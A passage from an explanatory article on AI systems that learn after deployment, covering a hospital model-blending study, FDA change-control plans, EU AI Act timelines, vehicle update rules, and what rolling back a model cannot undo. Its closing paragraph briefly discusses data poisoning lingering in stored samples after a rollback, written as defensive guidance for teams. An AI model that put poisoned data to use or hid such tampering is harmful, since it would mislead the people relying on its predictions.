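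They tested it on records of 108,002 hospital admissions from 2012 to 2020, predicting which patients would be diagnosed with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They measured the chance that a patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. This was 0.904 for the frozen model, 0.924 for the refitted model and 0.925 for the blend, so blending improved the ranking of patients little beyond what refitting achieved. But the blend's probabilities were more accurate than the refitted model's, and it came with a guarantee.

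The guarantee holds on average, but not at every moment or for every group of patients. When the refitted model suddenly deteriorated in a simulation, the blend also got worse, then recovered as weight moved away from the faulty model. A robot could blend its anchor and its adapting model in the same way, but it would need other protection while the blend recovered. The method also assumes that the system finds out the true outcomes, which is harder when its predictions influence treatment.

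### What regulators allow

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get some future changes authorised in advance. Its guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that such a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their effects on safety and effectiveness.

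FDA officials explained the December 2024 version of the guidance in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025). Once the agency authorises a plan, a manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application if each change follows the plan's methods and meets its performance criteria. Plans are optional, and a manufacturer without one can apply separately for each significant change.

According to National Law Review, the guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as changes that people make, so it permits learning in use if the plan describes it. Healthcare Dive adds that the manufacturer should state whether changes will differ between clinics or patients. As of December 2024, however, the AI devices on the market were still locked, meaning they didn't learn in use.

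In the FDA's 510(k) process, a common approval route, a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before any changes under that plan, which limits bio-creep. But RAPS (2024) reports that once the FDA has cleared a later submission that includes the changes, the changed device can serve as the comparison. Some bio-creep is therefore still possible across several submissions.

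The EU's AI Act also permits learning after sale. If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires its provider to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The provider could document them by describing the model's reachable set.

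These duties don't apply yet because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The amendment also exempts products under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers many robots, from the Act's direct application. The European Commission can instead add AI requirements under that regulation, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

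Cars mostly come under separate vehicle-approval law. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the EU, requires a manufacturer to check before each software update whether it affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs their agreement first. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The regulation treats an update as a package that moves the software to a new version, so a model that retrained itself inside the car would not fit the procedure easily.

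### What restoring the old version can't undo

Switching models at the wrong moment can be dangerous. If a car is halfway through a junction when its model goes back to giving each manoeuvre a 50% probability, the planner may stop the car in the path of the oncoming vehicle. The car should use a cautious fallback policy to finish or abandon its manoeuvre, then restore the anchor.

Automatic responses need testing for the same reason. In Han and colleagues' experiments, an alarm made the adapter reset its estimate of its own uncertainty, which probably caused it to learn too much from the next few observations. With immediate feedback, the errors grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs. Removing only the reset reduced this to one run.

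When the team restores the anchor, it also has to stop the model from learning. Otherwise the same update rule will run on similar data and could produce the same fault again.

Restoring an earlier version of a model doesn't undo the effects of the newer one, such as an injury caused by a robot. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but not the replies the model had already given.

People may also have adapted to the version that the team removes. Suppose delivery robots learned to brake early for everyone, and pedestrians learned that they could safely step out in front of them. The old model still predicts that people will wait at the kerb. It would pass its original tests, but those tests are based on how people behaved before. If the anchor has been running beside the adapting model, the team can tell from its recent errors whether it is still fit to use. If it isn't, the robots should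 slow down or stop until the team has a suitable model.

Misleading data can also remain in the samples the system stores to prevent forgetting, in the past errors that set the size of its predicted regions, or in the recent cases used to test the next version. If poisoning began ten days before the alarm, restoring the version from before the poisoning also discards what the model learned from sound data during those ten days. The team can recover that learning by rerunning the logged updates without the suspect data, if it can identify which data those are.
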